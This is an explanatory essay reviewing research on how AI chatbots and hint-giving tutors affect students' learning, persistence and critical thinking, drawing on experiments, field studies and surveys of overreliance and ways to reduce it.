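Students are most likely to let an AI think for them when it gives answers on request. In experiments on mathematics and reading, people who had this kind of help did worse once they lost it. Hints seem to prevent much of this decline, but students who get them haven't clearly done better than students who practise without AI. Some students also avoid tools that make them reason. Most of this research used plain chatbots rather than characters, and little of it measured critical thinking.

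### Effort, fluency and trust

When a student asks a chatbot whether a study shows that vitamins protect the heart, it can point out within seconds that people who take vitamins may also exercise more. The student then doesn't have to think of that explanation. The psychologist Daniel Willingham, whom 张 quotes, argues that learning comes from mental work that usually takes effort, and that AI takes away the effort.

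Students can also mistake a fluent reply for their own understanding. 张 describes research from 2021 in which people who had searched Google tended to mistake what they found for what they already knew, and overestimated how well they could answer without the internet. Search users have to choose and compare pages, whereas a chatbot does that for its users.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings for AI. Secondary-school students who relied on AI-generated notes found comprehension tasks easier than students who took their own notes did, but remembered less. In other studies, students with AI tools worked faster and felt more confident, yet had trouble explaining their own solutions. The student with the vitamin question may likewise agree with every sentence of the reply and conclude that they could have written it.

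Trust adds to the problem because people check a system less when it seems competent, even if its output conflicts with what they know. Psychologists call this automation bias. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey in which office workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. In a critical-thinking lesson, a more accurate chatbot gives students more reason to believe it and fewer chances to practise catching mistakes.

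### Could a character make students trust too much?

A character might strengthen this trust. Students may defer to a tutor because tutors are supposed to know the answer, or hesitate to doubt a companion they like. Lehman's experiments gave some sign that a tutor's authority matters. But a warm character could also help by encouraging a student to keep trying when a problem seems hopeless.

The main studies of overreliance used assistants with no distinctive personality, so they can't show how a character's presentation affects it. An experiment could give all students the same model and the same answers, a few of them wrong, and vary only how the character presents itself. Half the characters would be warm and half neutral, and within each half some would claim to be experts and others fellow students. Researchers could then count how many errors students caught and test them later without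 AI. Comparing a charming tutor with an ordinary chatbot would be less informative, because the two might also give different answers.

### What a few minutes of help can do

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 paid online participants in the United States. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems and then three more on their own. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and solution, so a participant only had to type "answer?" to get the result. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. The comparison group did all 15 without AI.

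Participants saw the correct solution after a mistake, could skip any problem, and lost nothing by answering wrongly. Someone who skips when they could guess without penalty has probably stopped trying, so the researchers used skipping to measure giving up.

The second experiment repeated the first with a better design. The third used SAT practice reading questions, five with the assistant and three without. Each experiment took about 15 minutes. The table shows the results for the final three problems, when nobody had AI.

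| Experiment | Solved after AI help | Solved, no AI at any point | Skipped after AI help | Skipped, no AI at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. After all exclusions, 185 of 191 people remained in the AI group, but only 120 of 163 in the other group. The second experiment instead screened people with a pretest taken without AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

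The evidence that students score lower is stronger than the evidence that they give up. All three experiments found lower scores, but only one well-designed experiment, the one on reading, found significantly more skipping. It counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time.

Lower scores don't necessarily mean that AI damaged anyone's ability. People without AI got more practice with fractions because they worked through the problems while many AI users copied answers. Practice explains the reading results less convincingly, because five questions are too few to teach much reading comprehension. A loss of motivation seems more likely there. Reading comprehension is closer to critical thinking than fractions are, but understanding what a passage claims is different from judging whether the claim is true.

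Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people give up. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can do alone. A student who has always asked Dr. Quinn for the rival explanation may give up on the vitamin study after half a minute, because they have never found one by thinking for longer.

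These effects could be brief, since participants took the tests immediately and may have been annoyed at losing the assistant without warning. The second experiment tried to account for that annoyance by giving the comparison group a sidebar of old solutions and then removing it too, but losing the sidebar is a smaller loss than losing an assistant that answers everything. The participants also had no grade at stake, so students in a course might try harder.

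### Would a tutor that hints avoid the harm?

At the end of the second experiment, participants who had access to AI said how they had used it. The table compares their final scores with those of people who never had access.

| Use of the assistant | Participants | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |
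| No access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that a tutor that only gives hints would prevent the harm. Neither group in the last two rows had help, but people who declined it scored 12 points higher than people who never had the option. Those who turn down easy answers are probably more able or determined, even though the groups had similar pretest scores. The same could be true of people who asked for hints.

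Even at face value, the result is only moderately encouraging, because people who asked for hints did only about as well as people without AI. Hints may avoid the harm of ready answers without teaching students more than ordinary practice would. Liu and colleagues consider it an open question whether a Socratic AI could keep the benefits of help without reducing persistence.

### The Turkish experiment and later evidence

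In the field study in Türkiye, published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had already tested a guarded tutor. They randomly assigned students to a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, a tutor with safeguards that steered it towards hints, or no AI. All the students then took a closed-book mathematics test.

The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent, compared with 48 percent for the plain chatbot, but this advantage did not carry over to the test. Cohn, Rayala and colleagues (2026) write in *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* that the guardrails largely prevented the 17 percent loss that followed use of the plain chatbot, while Liu and colleagues say they prevented part of it.

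GPT-4 is now an old model, and the experiment covered short sessions in one subject, but later work suggests the basic problem is wider. Choudhuri and colleagues cite an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on tests weeks later. Rani and colleagues found a similar pattern when people judged news items, a task closer to critical thinking.

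In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. The pupils chose their own general-purpose AI tools and how to use them. Within about six months of starting, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and the time they spent on each assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Their monthly exam scores fell by 20 percent. Losses on entrance exams, which cover several years of material, took about two years to reach 18 percent for college and 24 percent for high school.

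The fall in monthly scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, which the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls extraordinarily large. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging a pupil's marks across seven to nine subjects makes the standard deviation unusually small. On the more common single-subject scale, the loss would be about 0.7 standard deviations, still more than twice the usual benefit of a tutoring program.

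Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, so a pupil who lost interest in school might have started using it and stopped studying at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users' and non-users' scores had followed the same trend before the users started, and that drops this large were extremely rare among non-users. Occasional illness or boredom is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But pupils reported from memory when they had started using AI, and a result this large needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

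About 81 percent of AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that they had probably had the AI do it. Those who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams. They may have been more conscientious, although their earlier achievement was similar. The losses were largest in social sciences such as politics and geography, so trials in mathematics may not overstate the danger for other subjects. However, none of these exams tested critical thinking.

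AI tutors can also improve learning. Cohn and colleagues cite a randomised study by Kestin and others in which Harvard undergraduates made larger gains in physics with a carefully designed AI tutor than in an active-learning lesson. This is an unusually favourable case, because the students were motivated and the tool was well designed.

### Metacognitive laziness

Students can also stop monitoring their own work, which Fan and colleagues call "metacognitive laziness". In their study, cited by Choudhuri and colleagues, students who revised essays with ChatGPT became less motivated to rely on their source material when progress felt effortless. A student revising an essay on breakfast might accept a smoother paragraph without checking whether the cited study supports the new wording.

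This matters for critical thinking because better wording can make a weaker claim look sound. But calling it laziness can mislead, since that suggests a fault in the student. In Liu and colleagues' better-designed experiments, the AI group did worse. People were assigned to AI help at random, so laziness beforehand can't easily explain the result. The ease of getting an answer probably encouraged people to stop trying. These later experiments did not observe how people monitored their own reasoning, so they support the general concern but don't confirm Fan's account of it.

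### Trust, routine use and reflection

Most experiments on overreliance last minutes or weeks. Choudhuri and colleagues examined whether routine use of AI is associated with weaker habits of thought across students' coursework. In spring 2025, they surveyed 299 students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at five North American universities. Students rated their agreement with statements about how much they trusted AI, how they used it, and how they thought about their work.

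In the statistical model, students one standard deviation higher in trust tended to be 0.64 standard deviations higher in routine use. Students one standard deviation higher in use tended to be 0.66 lower in reflection, 0.41 lower in critical thinking and 0.21 lower in need for understanding, which is the wish to know why an answer is right. Multiplying the first two figures gives the link between trust and reflection that runs through use:

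0.64 × (−0.66) ≈ −0.42

Students who liked technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers were more prone to letting the AI do the thinking, and experience with AI did not reduce this tendency. A teacher can't assume that the students who are best with computers also use chatbots most carefully.

The survey can't show that AI weakened anyone's thinking. Students who already dislike reflecting may turn to AI more often, and a heavy workload could leave a student with little time to reflect and a strong reason to ask ChatGPT. The model doesn't rule out these explanations, because the researchers assumed the direction of each effect in advance. They surveyed each student only once, so they couldn't see whether AI use or reduced reflection came first.

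They also relied on students' own ratings of their reflection and critical thinking. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations rather than causes, but they propose a cycle in which routine AI use weakens intellectual habits, and weaker habits lead to more use. Researchers would need to test this by following the same students over time, and preferably by changing how some of them use AI.

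### Hints, first attempts and fading support

The evidence favours hints over ready answers, at least for avoiding harm. Even *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review from Microsoft, which sells AI tools, warns that general-purpose chatbots without such guardrails can harm critical thinking. But students can avoid thinking even when a tutor offers hints. Cohn and colleagues cite research on older tutoring programs in which students asked for one hint after another until the answer appeared. In AutoTutor, a student can likewise type "I don't know" until the explanation arrives. A tutor could ask for a new attempt before each hint, although students might still type nonsense to move on.

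Another remedy is for students to form their own view and reasons before asking the AI, so that its answer doesn't lead them. Thomas Nygren of Uppsala University, whom 张 also quotes, advises this, and an earlier study by Choudhuri and others supports it. In that study, software engineering students benefited when they used AI to clarify a concept or get unstuck after working independently, but ran into trouble when they used it before they understood the basics.

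A first attempt isn't enough if the student then only asks the AI to confirm it, as Zahra and colleagues' statistics students often did. A tutor could make the attempt more useful by asking the student to compare it with a rival view. In the vitamin example, a student who wrote "they live longer because of the vitamins" would have to decide whether exercise explains the result better.

Help should also fade as students improve. Cohn and colleagues examined reliance in a high-school class where 11 pairs of students built computer models of moving objects. Their agent, CoSMoAgent, ran on GPT-5 and played a knowledgeable peer, a role between tutor and co-learner. It worked in three stages:

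1. It used the activity log and the students' model to infer what they understood and how they were working.
2. It chose a kind of response, such as a probing question, a hint or a suggested action.
3. It turned that choice into a reply, favouring questions and hints over answers.

If two students' simulated truck never slows down, CoSMoAgent could check whether they had included acceleration in their model. A system with access only to the chat would have to rely on their description. CoSMoAgent could then ask them what should happen to the truck's speed each second, without supplying the missing step.

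As pairs mastered the tasks, they explained their understanding better and asked for help less often. Designers hope a scaffold will have this effect, but the pattern doesn't prove that the agent reduced reliance. Students need less help as their model gets closer to working, and some may have stopped asking because the agent wouldn't answer. Cohn and colleagues report that students valued its questions but were often frustrated that it withheld answers. As pairs improved, the agent moved from probing towards suggesting actions and extending their reasoning, rather than simply withdrawing.

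The study had no comparison group and covered physics and programming, not critical thinking in general. But it does show why completed work is a poor measure of learning. Two of the pairs differed greatly in how well they mastered the tasks and how much they used the agent, yet improved by similar amounts from pre-test to post-test.

### Training students to reason

Teachers can also teach reasoning separately from AI use. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment that researchers at Bocconi University in Italy ran with the company. More than 1,000 first-year students wrote marketing recommendations for the university's merchandise store. The researchers randomly assigned the students by class period to get ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The training used a game, examples, questions and feedback, and had nothing to do with AI.

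Access to ChatGPT (using the older GPT-4o model) raised grades by almost a full point on a five-point scale. Students with ChatGPT also offered more ideas and made recommendations more like those of experts. The training did not raise grades, but students who received it explained more clearly why their ideas might work and when they might fail. As a group, they also produced a wider range of ideas. Students who got both ChatGPT and the training showed both sets of benefits.

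The breakfast claim requires causal reasoning, which is an important part of critical thinking. Students who had the training but not ChatGPT wrote without its help, so their clearer explanations are better evidence of their own thinking than the high grades of the ChatGPT group. But the researchers used automated text analysis to look for signs of causal reasoning, and students fresh from the training may have used more cause-and-effect language without reasoning much better.

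OpenAI stresses that students weren't simply handing over their assignments, because they still had to decide what to ask, evaluate the replies and choose what to submit. But a student can make these choices with very little thought. OpenAI reports no later test without AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training protects students from overreliance. It does suggest that a grade for polished work can miss good reasoning, and that teachers who want better reasoning need to assess it directly.

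### When students choose the tool that answers

A tutor that withholds answers can help only students who keep using it. Lixiang Yan, an education researcher at Tsinghua University, told *Nature* that some students were reluctant to use AI tools that kept asking them to explain their reasoning and compare answers. According to 张, they found this slow and preferred ChatGPT, which gave them answers directly.

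This report covers only some of Yan's students and doesn't estimate how common the problem is, but other evidence also suggests that students often use AI to get answers. In Hilliger and colleagues' study, students mostly used the Socratic tutor this way. The Hechinger Report describes Anthropic data in which students asked the company's chatbot, Claude, for direct answers almost half the time. Anthropic couldn't always tell whether these students were practising or cheating, and a direct answer is sometimes all a student needs.

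Trials can easily miss this problem. Researchers who assign students to a guarded tutor learn what happens when students use it, but at home those students can open another chatbot as soon as Dr. Quinn asks a second question. The students who leave are probably those who most dislike effort, so a study of only regular users will make the tutor look better than it is. Researchers should include in their results every student they offered the tutor to, and ask students what other AI tools they used.

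Teachers may be able to persuade some students to stay. Cohn and colleagues recommend preparing students for an agent that withholds answers, since much of the frustration comes from expecting a tool that does the work. A teacher could let a class try the vitamin question with an ordinary chatbot, then ask everyone to judge a similar claim alone. Students who struggle would have a reason to accept the agent's questions, though no study described here has tested this exercise.

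Yan also found that an AI agent could complete all the work in an online course, including answering questions and joining discussions. A student could presumably have such an agent talk to a Socratic tutor for them, and the transcript might show excellent reasoning that the student had never even read. Some American university teachers now give marks for writing in class, spoken answers and records of how students worked. The records are the easiest of these to fake, because an agent can produce them too.
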